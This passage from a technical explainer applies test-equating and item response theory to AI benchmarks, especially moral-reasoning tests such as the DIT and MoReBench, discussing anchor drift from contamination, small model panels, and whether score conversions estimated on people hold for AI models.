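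An analyst can also avoid the joining step by fitting both versions together, with one set of parameters for each shared item. This puts both versions on a common scale from the start. However, the model then treats each anchor as equally hard in both groups, so a changed anchor is easier to miss. Fixing the anchors at their old values and estimating only the new items and abilities has the same drawback, but it keeps old scores unchanged when a new version arrives.

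Once the items are on one scale, ability estimates from either version are comparable. To publish totals instead, the analyst adds up the pass probabilities for all the items in each version, which gives the expected total at any ability. In Cook and Eignor's example, a 45 on the new form corresponds to an ability of 1.59, and a person with that ability has an expected score of 43.3 on the old form, which was harder. The method works even for totals that nobody obtained. Strictly, it relates expected scores, but test programs apply it to actual scores because the results have looked reasonable. Cook and Eignor also warn that no method can equate tests that differ greatly in content, difficulty or reliability, including IRT, which is commonly believed to do so.

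### When an anchor drifts

If the third anchor leaks into the training data of the models that take the new version, more of them pass it, and its difficulty on the new scale drops from 1.2 to 0.3. The average difference between the scales falls to zero, so the analyst concludes that no shift is needed and leaves the model's ability at 1.1, which is 0.3 too high.

Mean/sigma does much worse, because its extra flexibility is risky with so few anchors. Before the leak, it converts the model's 1.1 to 0.84. After the leak, the three anchors are closer together on the new scale. The method corrects for this as if the scales had different units, stretching every ability by a factor of 1.64, so the model's 1.1 becomes 1.81.

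The leak shows in the table's differences, which were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 and are now 0.3, 0.4 and −0.7. An analyst who drops the third item gets a shift of 0.35 and an ability of 0.75, close to the correct 0.8. Using the median difference, 0.3, gives exactly 0.8. Low discrimination is another possible sign of a leak. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, found that contaminated items had lower discrimination as well as lower difficulty.

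*Equating Tests*, a tutorial on Rasch analysis, demonstrates the usual check on 28 items shared by two school tests. The analyst fits a Rasch model to each test separately, shifts one set of item difficulties so that the means agree, and lists each item's remaining difference. An item is suspect if that difference is more than about twice its standard error. More than half of the 28 items are suspect by this rule, so the analyst can't just delete every suspect item. The tutorial removes four items by judgment, which changes the shift from 1.02 to 1.11.

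All four of those items had differences in the same direction. If the analyst had instead removed the four items with the largest differences regardless of direction, the shift would have stayed at 1.02. The tutorial says there is no standard procedure and suggests that several researchers choose independently and compare notes. Fixing the rule before seeing its effect on the scores would be safer still. The tutorial also recommends using more than 30 anchors, so that no single one has much effect on the shift.

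An item can drift even if it hasn't leaked, because its place in the test can change its difficulty. *Equating Tests* shows this with the 2003 international PISA survey. Pupils got one mathematics item right 43.9% of the time when it was in the first quarter of the booklet and 30.1% of the time when it was in the last. The difference is about 0.6 logits, twice the whole shift in the example.

These checks find only anchors that are inconsistent with the others. If two of the three had leaked, the sound one would look like the outlier. If all three had become 0.9 easier, the differences would be as consistent as they were originally, and the model's estimated ability would be 1.7 instead of 0.8. Only outside evidence, such as when the items became public, can reveal this.

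An AI judge can cause the same problem, because an update to the judge may make every anchor look easier at once. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-scored items and having the current judge rescore them at intervals. Since the items and their human scores stay the same, any change in the judge's scores must come from the judge itself.

### Ratings, rankings and mixed traits

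Many moral tests have no right or wrong answers to feed into these formulas. On the Defining Issues Test (DIT), people rate each item from 1 to 5. A graded response model handles such ratings by giving each item several thresholds:

$$P(X_{pi} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_p-b_{ik})}}$$

A five-point rating needs four thresholds. Suppose they are −2, −1, 0.5 and 2, the discrimination is 1, and the person's ability is 0.5. The chance of a rating of at least 4 is 50% and the chance of a 5 is 18%, so the chance of exactly 4 is 32%.

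Estimating the thresholds requires answers in every category. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) fitted a related rating-scale model to language models' answers to a questionnaire about using computers. With four answer categories, the fit had not converged after 2,000 rounds. It converged once the researchers merged the two lowest categories, but this did not recover the lower end of the scale.

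Rankings are harder to model because IRT assumes that answers to different items are independent once ability is taken into account. On the DIT, ranking one item first prevents every other item in that dilemma from coming first. The points for the four ranks always add up to ten in each dilemma, so the points for 11 of the items determine the points for the twelfth. Even the ratings are not fully independent, because all 12 items in a dilemma share a story. A model that ignores this dependence treats one person's reaction to the Heinz dilemma as 12 separate pieces of evidence, so its standard errors are too small. One solution is to treat each dilemma as a single item, scored by the points given to its postconventional statements.

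*Stages of moral judgment development* applied IRT to 55,319 DITs and found the stages in the expected order, but the difficulty of a stage differed from story to story. It describes the results as compatible with a single dimension of moral development. Epstein had found no clear evidence of a specific stage order, but that study included only 234 people and used an older procedure, so the larger study deserves more weight.

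The study concludes that its results also support DIT2 by implication. That is reasonable as a claim about the theory behind both tests, but it doesn't provide a way to convert scores between them. DIT2 uses different stories, and if a stage's difficulty depends on the story, the difficulties from the original test don't carry over.

The two versions have no dilemmas in common, so an item-level link would have to rely on people who took both. The 200 who did so in 1999 are far too few to calibrate all the items, since a graded model of all the ratings would have 660 item parameters. But large samples exist for each version, so an analyst could calibrate each one on its own sample and use the 200 people only to estimate A and B. If their ability estimates on the two versions correlated at about .79, as their N2 scores did, the shift would have a standard error of only about 0.05 standard deviations.

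All the statistical models so far assume a single ability, which is clearly wrong for AI safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated each AI model's ability on each of the eight benchmarks and looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. They interpret the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. AI models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −.67 and −.77.

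If a new version of a mixed safety benchmark has more harmless requests, it becomes harder for strict models and easier for permissive ones, so no single shift corrects the scores of both. The obvious remedy is to use separate scales for harmful and harmless requests. Similarly, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) found in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* that, for capability benchmarks, a separate one-dimensional model for each benchmark worked better than either a joint one-dimensional model or a multidimensional one.

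### Scales calibrated on AI models

Most current uses of IRT in AI evaluation are meant to save money by asking fewer questions. They are relevant to version changes because each model may get a different selection of items, which is effectively its own version of the benchmark. Comparisons between models then depend entirely on the item calibration.

Hofmann and colleagues calibrated six benchmarks with the 2PL on 102 language models, leaving out the six models they meant to test and close relatives of those models. They then held the item parameters fixed. After each answer, their method re-estimates the model's ability and chooses the item with the highest information,

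$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

which favors discriminating items that the model has about an even chance of passing. They tested snapshots of the six models taken during training. On MMLU, the general knowledge test, the method gave steadier and more valid results than random selection with fifty times fewer items. Validity here meant predicting a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same capability. Compared with an earlier method that also used ten items per benchmark, the average error in predicted rank fell from 20.0 places to 10.1.

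*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* works on a larger scale and adds a third parameter for the chance that a weak model guesses an item correctly. Fitting thousands of items at once would take too long, so it calibrates subsets of at least 100 items separately and links them by mean/sigma. The same models answered every subset, so the separate scales should have been close before linking. Testing stops when the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. On HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark with 5,600 items, 41 items were enough to come within 0.157 of the full-bank ability estimate on average, on a scale where models run from about −3 to 3. Between 23% and 31% of models moved more than ten places from their ranking by plain accuracy.

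*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* uses a much smaller panel of nine models, each of which attempted every item 40 times. It keeps an item only if at least one of the nine passed it between 20% and 80% of the time, and fits a Rasch model with the panel's average ability set to zero. The item difficulties then stay fixed, so only ability has to be estimated for a new model. New items can be added to the scale by running the same nine models on them. This design is attractive for a benchmark that will probably be revised, as long as all nine models remain available.

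Ability scales can also separate models that score close to the maximum. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), 19 models with scores between 0.95 and 1.00 on the safety benchmark HarmBench had widely different ability estimates. Some of that spread comes from the scale itself, because even if all items were equally hard, going from 95% to 99% would add 1.65 logits, more than going from 50% to 80%. The differences also have large standard errors, since models near the ceiling fail very few items.

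### Joining benchmarks from average scores

Item-level answers are often unavailable. Ho and colleagues apply the same kind of formula to whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The scale again has an arbitrary origin and unit, which they fix by giving WinoGrande, a benchmark of commonsense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. They drop models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, then fit C, D and α by least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65, which correspond to predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

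An old and a new version can enter this model as two benchmarks. Solving for C in one equation and substituting it into the other gives the conversion that the model implies:

$$\text{logit}(s_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha_{\text{new}}}{\alpha_{\text{old}}}\,\text{logit}(s_{\text{old}}) + \alpha_{\text{new}}(D_{\text{old}}-D_{\text{new}})$$

This is a straight line on the logit scale, the same form that Costa fitted to MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Costa could use only the six systems with scores on both, while Ho and colleagues' model also uses scores from systems tested on only one version and several other benchmarks. The extra scores help only if a single capability accounts for all of them.

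Averages hide information that item data would show. If half of a benchmark's items are trivial and half are impossible, every model scores 50%, and the formula can fit this only with a very flat slope. An analyst who has only averages can't find a leaked item, remove it and rescore the rest. The formula also lets scores fall to 0%, even though guessing would average 25% on a four-option test.

Ho and colleagues think their statistical model overestimates the difficulty of newly released benchmarks, because most AI models score near the bottom, where the curve is flat. The same could happen with a new version deliberately made much harder. Many of the scores Ho and colleagues use also come from outside sources that tested different models under different conditions.

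*Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) combined item-level MMLU results from two public leaderboards and found systematic differences in ability between the two sets of records. Some models were on both leaderboards, so the testing procedure probably accounts for part of the difference.

### Small and related samples of models

Cook and Eignor report that the SAT program calibrated each item on 2,500 to 3,000 people, using the three-parameter model. AI benchmarks seldom have a tenth as many test-takers. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (2026), Jiang, Kwon and colleagues ran simulations under 18,000 conditions based on six widely used benchmarks. They found that traditional fitting methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and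 rankings when there were few models or the models' abilities were not normally distributed. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), an IRT study of coding agents, reports that item parameters were recovered poorly with 30 test-takers.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated Rasch difficulties from only 12 models of very different sizes. It checked them by leaving out one model at a time, which is lenient because any two of the resulting estimates share nearly all their models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a harder test, splitting their models into two halves and picking the 25 most discriminating items in the first. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. Adding priors that pull extreme values toward typical ones raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

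A sample of models may be large enough to link two scales but too small to check individual anchors. With N independent models that each answer once, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is at least 2/√N, or 0.58 logits for 12 models. If a different 12 models took each version, the difference for one anchor would have a standard error of at least 0.82, and the analyst could not tell the leak in the example, which moved an item by 0.9, from noise. Detecting it would take about 40 models per version. The average shift is easier to estimate because errors partly cancel across anchors. With 20 anchors and the same 24 models, its standard error could be as low as 0.18.

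The calculation assumes that the models are independent, but models from one developer often pass and fail the same items. If 40 models belong to eight families of five, and their results on an item correlate at .5 within a family after allowing for ability, they give only about as much information as 13 independent models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* tested this by leaving out whole families and found that its item parameters carried over reasonably well, but it had thousands of models.

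Repeated runs of the same model don't add independent test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu describe a medical ethics study by Ebara and colleagues that treated repeated runs of four language models as simulated respondents, alongside three physicians. Item difficulties estimated this way mostly reflect how those four models behave.

Some systems output the probability they assign to the correct option, which gives more information about each model than whether its answer was right or wrong. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong answers. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and they may not exist in a usable form for models that reason at length before answering.

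Researchers with a small panel can use simulation to check what conclusions it can support. Following Jiang and colleagues' advice, *Model or Scaffold?* simulated answers from the fitted model, refit the model to those answers, and compared the new estimates with the known parameters. The same method would show the likely error in a shift or a converted ability, provided the models in the simulated panel are as closely related as those in the real one.

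## Whether a conversion estimated on people holds for AI models

A developer revising a moral benchmark may pay people to take both versions, estimate a conversion from their scores, and apply it to AI models that took only one version. In the invented example, linear conversion turned a model's 74 on version B into 85 on version A. Those two scores represent the same relative standing among the people whose scores were used to estimate the conversion. But the model might have scored much higher or lower than 85 on A, because the revision may have changed the difficulty by different amounts for people and for models.

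### The six requirements for equating

The six requirements that Moses lists for equating are a useful checklist for judging whether a conversion estimated on people holds for AI models. They are ideals that real tests meet only approximately, and critics have called them vague or even impossible.

Both versions must measure the same construct. For people, the usual evidence is a correlation between the versions that is about as high as their reliabilities allow, but a correlation found in people doesn't show that the same is true of models. Suppose version A consists of published dilemmas and version B of unpublished ones. People have to think about both, whereas a model's training data may include discussions of A's dilemmas. The two versions could then measure the same thing in people and different things in models. To check this, an analyst needs models' scores on both versions.

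The testing conditions must also be the same. Moses includes instructions, layout, timing, scoring, permitted aids and the choice of paper or computer, and some conditions outside the developer's control, such as how much is at stake and how test-takers prepared. Changing these can affect even people's scores. In large surveys of fourth and eighth graders, mathematics items were harder on a screen than on paper. For a model, the conditions include the prompt, the training data and anything earlier in the conversation. In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave ChatGPT the escaped prisoner dilemma, and it chose to report the man. After Han asked it to draw moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail* and it did so, it chose not to report him.

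The two versions must have equal and high reliability. Reliability depends on the test-takers as well as the test, and it falls when the test-takers are more alike. The published figures for DIT2, a standard deviation of 17.19 and a reliability of .81, imply that measurement error has a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. If the true scores of a set of models had a standard deviation of only 4 points, and the error were the same, the reliability among those models would be about .22. Repeated runs would not remove the error that comes from having only five dilemmas.

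It must not matter to test-takers which version they take, whatever their ability. Formally, test-takers with the same ability θ should have the same distribution of scores on A as of converted scores from B:

$$P(e(X_B) \le x \mid \theta) = P(X_A \le x \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here *e* is the conversion. Even if average scores are equal after conversion, a weak test-taker should prefer B if it is less reliable, because a lucky high score is more likely, and a strong one should prefer A. Frederic Lord proved that only perfectly reliable scores can strictly meet the condition that no test-taker has reason to prefer either version. AI models add another reason for a preference, since a developer whose model had trained on A's questions would want evaluators to use A, however well the conversion worked for people.

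The conversion must be reversible, so that converting a score from B to A and back returns the original. Linear and equipercentile conversion meet this requirement and regression does not, regardless of who takes the test. This is the only requirement that automatically carries over from people to models.

Finally, the conversion must be the same in every group of test-takers. This property is called population invariance, and researchers can test it directly.

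### Separate conversions for separate groups

When two tests differ in content, the conversion between their scores often differs across groups of people. Conversions between the ACT and the SAT, the two main American college admissions tests, are different for women and men. Moses attributes this largely to mathematics, which made up 25% of the ACT total score and 50% of the SAT total. A group that is stronger in mathematics than in its other subjects does relatively better on the SAT. Similarly, if a new version of a safety benchmark contained more harmless requests, the conversion from the old version would be different for strict and permissive models.

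The basic test is to estimate the conversion separately for people and AI models and compare the results. Suppose that in the invented example, ten AI models also took both versions.

| Group (all numbers invented) | Version A | Version B | 74 on B converts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 70 (SD 10) | 62 (SD 8) | 85 |
| 10 models | 80 (SD 6) | 76 (SD 6) | 78 |

The experts scored 82 on A. A model that scored 74 on B is three points above them under the conversion estimated on people, but four points below them under the conversion estimated on models.

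Dorans and Holland proposed a measure that combines such differences, the root mean square difference, which von Davier and Liu (2006), in *Population Invariance of Test Equating and Linking*, applied with colleagues to five American testing programs:

$$\text{RMSD}(x) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,[e_j(x)-e(x)]^2}}{\sigma_A}$$

Here, *e*ⱼ is the conversion in group *j*, *e* is the conversion in all groups combined, *w*ⱼ is the group's weight, and σ_A is the overall standard deviation on version A. A related measure, REMSD, averages the squared differences over all scores before taking the square root, which gives one number for the whole conversion.

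The weights affect the RMSD a lot when one group is small. If people and models count equally, the RMSD at a score of 74 is 0.40 standard deviations, or 3.9 points. If each group counts in proportion to its size, it is only 0.16 standard deviations, or 1.6 points, because the people outnumber the models twenty to one and the overall conversion is close to their own. The two groups' conversions are seven points apart, which neither figure shows. With only two groups, it is clearer to report that difference directly, as Kolen and Brennan suggest. Testing programs often treat a difference as important if it exceeds half a reporting unit, since smaller ones tend to disappear in rounding.

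The difference between the two conversions also needs a standard error. If the two versions correlate at .7 in both groups, the formula for linear conversion gives standard errors at this score of 0.9 points for the people's conversion and 1.5 for the models', so the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. Ten models would be enough to detect a seven-point difference but not a three-point one. Models from the same developer would provide less information than this calculation assumes.

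### Items that are harder for one group

Analysts can look for the same problem in individual items. An item shows differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another at equal ability. Item-level linking assumes that the shared items are free of it. Von Davier and Liu explain that if the item response model fits in both groups, the shared items should have the same parameters in each, apart from the arbitrary origin and unit of the scale. Analysts can test this the way they check for anchor drift, but comparing people with models instead of earlier candidates with later ones.

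Suppose that, once the two groups' scales are aligned, an item has a difficulty of 0 for people and 0.8 for models. Under the Rasch model, a person with an ability of 0 passes it 50% of the time, and a model with the same ability passes it 31% of the time. The conversion can still hold if A and B contain the same proportion of such items, because models are then disadvantaged equally on both versions. It fails when the disadvantage differs between versions. For example, if B's items are on average 0.3 harder for models than for people, while A's show no average difference, every model's estimated ability will be 0.3 lower on B than on A.

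If every item in both versions were harder for models by the same amount, the difference would go unnoticed, because aligning the scales removes it. For example, if every item were 0.5 harder for models, the data would look the same as if the models were 0.5 less able. This would not affect a conversion between versions, but it would bias a comparison between models and people.

With only a dozen models, estimates of a single item's difficulty are too uncertain for this test. Comparing whole groups of items, chosen in advance for a reason, is more practical. An obvious choice is to compare dilemmas that present only the important facts with dilemmas that mix them with many irrelevant ones.

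### Two experiments with published and new vignettes

Kilov and colleagues made roughly this comparison in two experiments, each with 12 short scenarios. In the first, they took three scenarios from each of four published sources. Six language models and 22 lay people answered five questions about them: which features matter morally, how much weight each deserves, why each matters, what the overall judgment should be, and what further information would help. Each person answered for three scenarios, so every scenario had four to six human answers. The researchers chose the best human answer for each scenario but used the first answer each model gave.

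Another 590 people then judged the answers in pairs. For each of the five abilities, they chose which of the two answers was better. The researchers analyzed these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength λ and has the same form as the Rasch model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lambda_i-\lambda_j)}}$$

Only differences in strength affect the probabilities, so the researchers set the lay group's strength to zero. A model with a strength of +0.33 would win about 58% of its comparisons with the human answers, and one with a strength of −0.35 would win about 41%.

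The second experiment used new vignettes. The researchers selected 30 stories from an unpublished collection of 351, replaced the names, and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language. A moral philosopher chose the best 12. Twelve professional moral philosophers and another 22 lay people answered these vignettes, and three philosophers answered each one. The researchers again chose the best answer from each group, and 586 new judges compared the answers.

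These are the results for identifying what matters morally.

| System | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | no significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | −0.21 |
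| Philosophers | not included | no significant difference |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than the lay group on any of the five abilities, and each did significantly better on at least one. On the new vignettes, three of the six models did worse at identifying the relevant features, and Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighing them (−0.34 and −0.17). No model differed significantly from the lay group in giving reasons or reaching a judgment, and Gemini still did better at asking for more information. The change was therefore mostly in identifying and weighing the relevant features, as the researchers had expected.

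Kilov and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have seen the published vignettes in training, or the writers of such vignettes may have already picked out and framed the relevant details. In an appendix, Kilov and colleagues describe how writers leave out background clutter, so a reader can assume that whatever remains is relevant. Writers also choose loaded verbs such as "steal" or "lie" and end with an explicit choice. The experiments cannot separate the two explanations, because the new vignettes were both unpublished and less carefully prepared in these ways. Most other tests also use material prepared like this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral competence and found only one in which a model had to extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information.

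The philosophers did no better than the lay group on any of the five abilities, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. Their training may help little with everyday interpersonal problems, or lay judges may not reward what it adds. Picking the best of several lay answers would also have narrowed the gap, although the researchers picked the best of the philosophers' answers too.

### What the reversal can show about versions

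The two sets of vignettes resemble two versions of a test. Some models did better than people on one set and worse on the other, which suggests a test-taker-by-version interaction. If so, a conversion estimated on people would give these models the wrong scores. But the experiments do not measure the version effect, meaning how much harder the new vignettes were for people. The lay group's strength is defined as zero in both experiments, so it would stay at zero even if people found the new vignettes twice as hard.

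The choice of human answers could also explain part of the reversal. Different people wrote them in each experiment, and the researchers picked the best by hand. If the 12 answers they picked were better the second time, every model's score would have fallen by the same amount without the models getting worse. The judges also changed, from a group in which 69% lived in the United States or Canada to one in which 73% lived in the United Kingdom.

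Differences between models do not have this problem, because the human reference cancels out. Claude was 0.03 behind DeepSeek on the published vignettes and 0.21 behind on the new ones. The published significance levels imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each strength, so this change of 0.18 is a little under twice its standard error. That is weak evidence that the new vignettes affected some models more than others, especially since this comparison uses the model with the largest fall. GPT-4o did not fall significantly below the lay group, but it had rewritten the new vignettes, which may have made them easier for it.

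The standard errors reflect the number of judgments but not the choice of vignettes, and 12 vignettes is a small sample of moral problems. The judges also disagreed: on average, 72% chose the more popular answer in the first experiment and 73% in the second. With this many judges per comparison, random choices would produce an average of a little over 60%, because the more popular answer always gets at least half the votes. The researchers acknowledge that judges may also have responded to style. All six models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current systems.

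A better test of invariance would have the same people and models answer both sets. Judges would score every answer against fixed criteria, so that the average human score could rise or fall between sets.

### AI models on a human developmental scale

In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the test to seven models and scored them with the P index. GPT-4 scored 55.68. Earlier research had found scores of about 30 for senior high school students, 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students, so Tanmay and colleagues placed GPT-4 at the level of a graduate student.

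Those norms are for a different version of the test. The researchers left out one of DIT1's six dilemmas, about a doctor and a suffering patient, because most models did not answer it. They added four dilemmas of their own and assigned the new statements to Kohlberg's stages themselves. The choice of dilemmas clearly affected the results. All the models did poorly on the escaped prisoner dilemma. Without it, GPT-4's score rises to 58.81 and an early version of ChatGPT scores 56.44, which puts both in the graduate range. GPT-4 was the only model in that range on the full set.

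The same score can also mean something different in a model. GPT-3 scored 29.84, close to the norm for senior high school students. In a teenager, a score of 30 is supposed to reflect a preference for arguments about personal interests or social rules. GPT-3, however, often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever their content, and ranking the statements at random would give 30.56 on average.

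Han compared ChatGPT with people on the same version, the behavioral DIT. ChatGPT chose the postconventional option in 11 of 24 questions, for a score of 45.83. The average among 1,596 undergraduates was 52.61, with a standard deviation of 21.74, and ChatGPT was at the 40th percentile. With only 24 questions, the sampling error is about 10 points if the answers are independent, so the 95% interval runs from about 26 to 66. The median student chose only one more postconventional option than ChatGPT. The two studies also used different norms. A score of 45.83 is below the undergraduate average on the behavioral DIT but near the top of the college range that Tanmay and colleagues used.

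Translating a benchmark creates another version of it, and the effect on scores depends on the model. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave three models the same nine dilemmas in several languages, after native speakers had checked most of the translations. GPT-4's scores changed little, while ChatGPT's varied widely and were no better than random in Hindi. A single correction for the Hindi version would therefore be wrong for at least one of these models.

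Newer models pose a different problem, because nearly all of them give answers at the top of the scale. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, AI judges assigned 86% of more than 600 free-form answers from 13 models to Kohlberg's stages 5 and 6, and 10% to stage 4. For people, the paper gives figures of roughly 20% at stages 5 and 6 and 50% at stage 4. The models' average stages ranged only from 5.00 to 6.00. Larger models tended to score higher, but size explained just 5% of the variance in the main analysis, and even a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 5.17.

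A developmental scale depends on people changing as they mature. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the theory behind the DIT as a gradual shift in emphasis from simpler schemas to more complex ones. A high score therefore suggests that a person has moved past simpler ways of thinking. There is no similar reason to think that a model that writes about universal rights has gone through the earlier stages. The scale also does little to distinguish test-takers who all score near the top. A conversion estimated on ninth graders through graduate students would have most of its data in a range where hardly any models score.

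The human comparison also has a weakness, because the human percentages come from earlier research and not from people's answers to the same prompts. An AI judge that assigns any mention of rights to stage 5 might put many people there too. People recognize postconventional arguments more readily than they produce them. The recent models produced such arguments almost all the time, while GPT-4 in 2023 gave them only a little over half of the available ranking points. This hints that the human pattern may be reversed in AI models, but it is only a hint because the models and scoring methods differ.

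### When a human-based conversion is still useful

An analyst can reply that a conversion based on people is worth reporting even if it is not an equating. Testing programs publish tables that relate ACT and SAT scores, even though the two are not interchangeable and the relation depends on the group of test takers. Similarly, if the distributions have the same shape, a 74 on version B is as unusual among people as an 85 on version A. This describes the human data, so it remains true however models behave.

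Predicting that a particular model would score about 85 on A requires evidence from models. Moses reports that some of the most serious problems in practice have come from estimating a conversion in one group and applying it to another. To check for this problem, the analyst gives a panel of models both versions, converts their B scores with the human conversion, and compares the results with their actual A scores. In the invented panel, the models' average of 76 on B converts to 87.5, but they averaged 80 on A. The human conversion overestimates their average by 7.5 points, so the analyst should not use it to predict models' scores.

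An analyst who can still test the model on version A doesn't need a conversion. A checked conversion is useful mainly when the developer has withdrawn the model or when version A's questions have leaked since the older scores were collected.

Another solution is to convert the experts' score. Because experts are people, converting their 82 on version A to 71.6 on version B assumes only that the conversion is the same for experts and lay people. The model's score of 74 on version B is then 2.4 points higher than the experts' score. When the model's score is instead converted to version A using the panel of models, it is four points lower than the experts' score. Both results can be correct, because a model may be better than experts at one set of dilemmas and worse at another.

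## Measuring a model against human experts

In the invented example, the result depends as much on the experts' average of 82 as on the conversion. To interpret that average, a reader needs to know who the experts were, how many took the test, and how the analyst combined their scores.

Researchers differ on who counts as a moral expert. Moral philosophers know the main theories and have practice finding weak arguments. Clinical ethicists advise doctors, patients and families in hospitals, so they have more experience with urgent, real decisions. Trained raters are experts in applying a scoring guide consistently, but may be no better than anyone else at resolving a dilemma.

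The experts' role in a study matters more than their job title. They may have taken the test, written the scoring criteria or judged other people's answers. Only those who took the test have scores, so only they provide a baseline.

### Experts as authors of the criteria

Fifty-three experts wrote the 23,018 criteria for the 1,000 scenarios in *MoReBench*. About 64% had a doctorate, and the rest had a lower degree and professional experience related to moral philosophy. For each scenario, an expert listed at least 20 things that a good analysis should contain or avoid, and a second expert reviewed the list.

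Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In one scenario, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition must decide whether to continue when a climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. Weighing the research against the climber's well-being is worth +3, and recommending that the team leave him behind is worth −3.

The AI judge is the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b. A response earns a criterion's weight if it meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and the regular score is the percentage of the total weight it earns. If a scenario had only three criteria, with weights of +3, +2 and −3, a response that met only the first would earn 3 points for meeting it and 3 for avoiding the negative criterion. That is 6 of the 8 possible points, for a score of 75.

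Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria, so the benchmark also has a length-corrected score:

$$\text{length-corrected score} = \text{regular score} \times \frac{1000}{\text{average length in characters}}$$

The length correction can reverse a comparison. GPT-5's final answers had a regular score of 73.2, against 65.5 for Claude Opus 4.1, but GPT-5's answers were much longer. After the correction, Claude led by 28.8 to 18.2.

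The correction also raises the scores of very short answers too much. Negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight, so a response earns roughly 10 points just for avoiding anything objectionable. If a model answered every dilemma with one harmless sentence of 100 characters, the correction would raise those 10 points to about 100, far above any real model's score. This is especially a problem for human baselines because people usually write less than models.

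MoReBench reports no human baseline, as Zhu and Lazar point out, but its judge has scored a few essays written by people. To test the criteria, the developers had six experts write essays of about 500 words on 30 scenarios. They wrote at three levels of quality, imitating a middle schooler, a college student and a trained philosopher. A second group of five experts wrote philosopher-level essays arguing for the opposite conclusions. The two philosopher-level sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, so the criteria don't seem to favor one conclusion over the other.

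These averages are the closest thing MoReBench has to an expert baseline, but their scale is unclear. The printed formula gives scores from −1 to 1, which would put the essays at about 77 on the 0-to-100 scale used for models. If the developers used the models' scale instead, the essays scored about 54. The final answers of 14 models averaged 72.3 and ranged from 63.4 to 77.6, so the philosophers' essays scored either about the same as the best model or well below the worst.

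The comparison would be unfair even if the scale were known. The models answered 500 scenarios, while the experts answered only 30. The experts also received a list of what a high-quality essay does, such as considering everyone affected, while the models got a one-line request for reasoning and a decision. On the other hand, the models' final answers averaged 4,926 characters, compared with about 3,000 for a 500-word essay. The weaker essays can't serve as a lay baseline because experts wrote them.

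### Experts as judges

Experts can also compare a model's answers with another person's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah advises readers. GPT-4 wrote advice on each dilemma after seeing one example of Appiah's style. All the dilemmas appeared after the model's release, so it could not have learned his answers in training.

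The judges didn't know which advice came from GPT-4. When they had to choose the more useful of the two answers, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

| Judges | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Lay people | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| Ethics experts (academics and clergy) | 55.5% |

Only the lay people's preference was statistically significant. The study assigned 11 experts to this task, and the 95% interval for their preference runs from about 34% to 75%, so the data are consistent with a clear preference for either source. A separate set of judges rated the usefulness of individual pieces of advice from 1 to 7. GPT-4's advice averaged 0.11 points higher, with an interval from −0.26 to 0.48.

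Appiah's advice is the only expert baseline in this study, because the ethics experts gave no advice of their own. One person's advice can't show how much ethicists differ, so the results can't show how GPT-4 compares with ethicists in general. The study also included no lay advice, so it can't place the model on a scale from lay people to experts. Meincke and colleagues collected these data in 2023, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

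Their later experiment shows why judges should not be told the source of each answer. Among lay participants who saw both answers, 53.2% of choices favored the human's advice when the sources were labeled, compared with 46.3% without labels, so the labels changed which source was preferred overall.

### A scale from lay people to experts

If lay people, experts and a model all have scores, an analyst can express the model's score as a calibration index:

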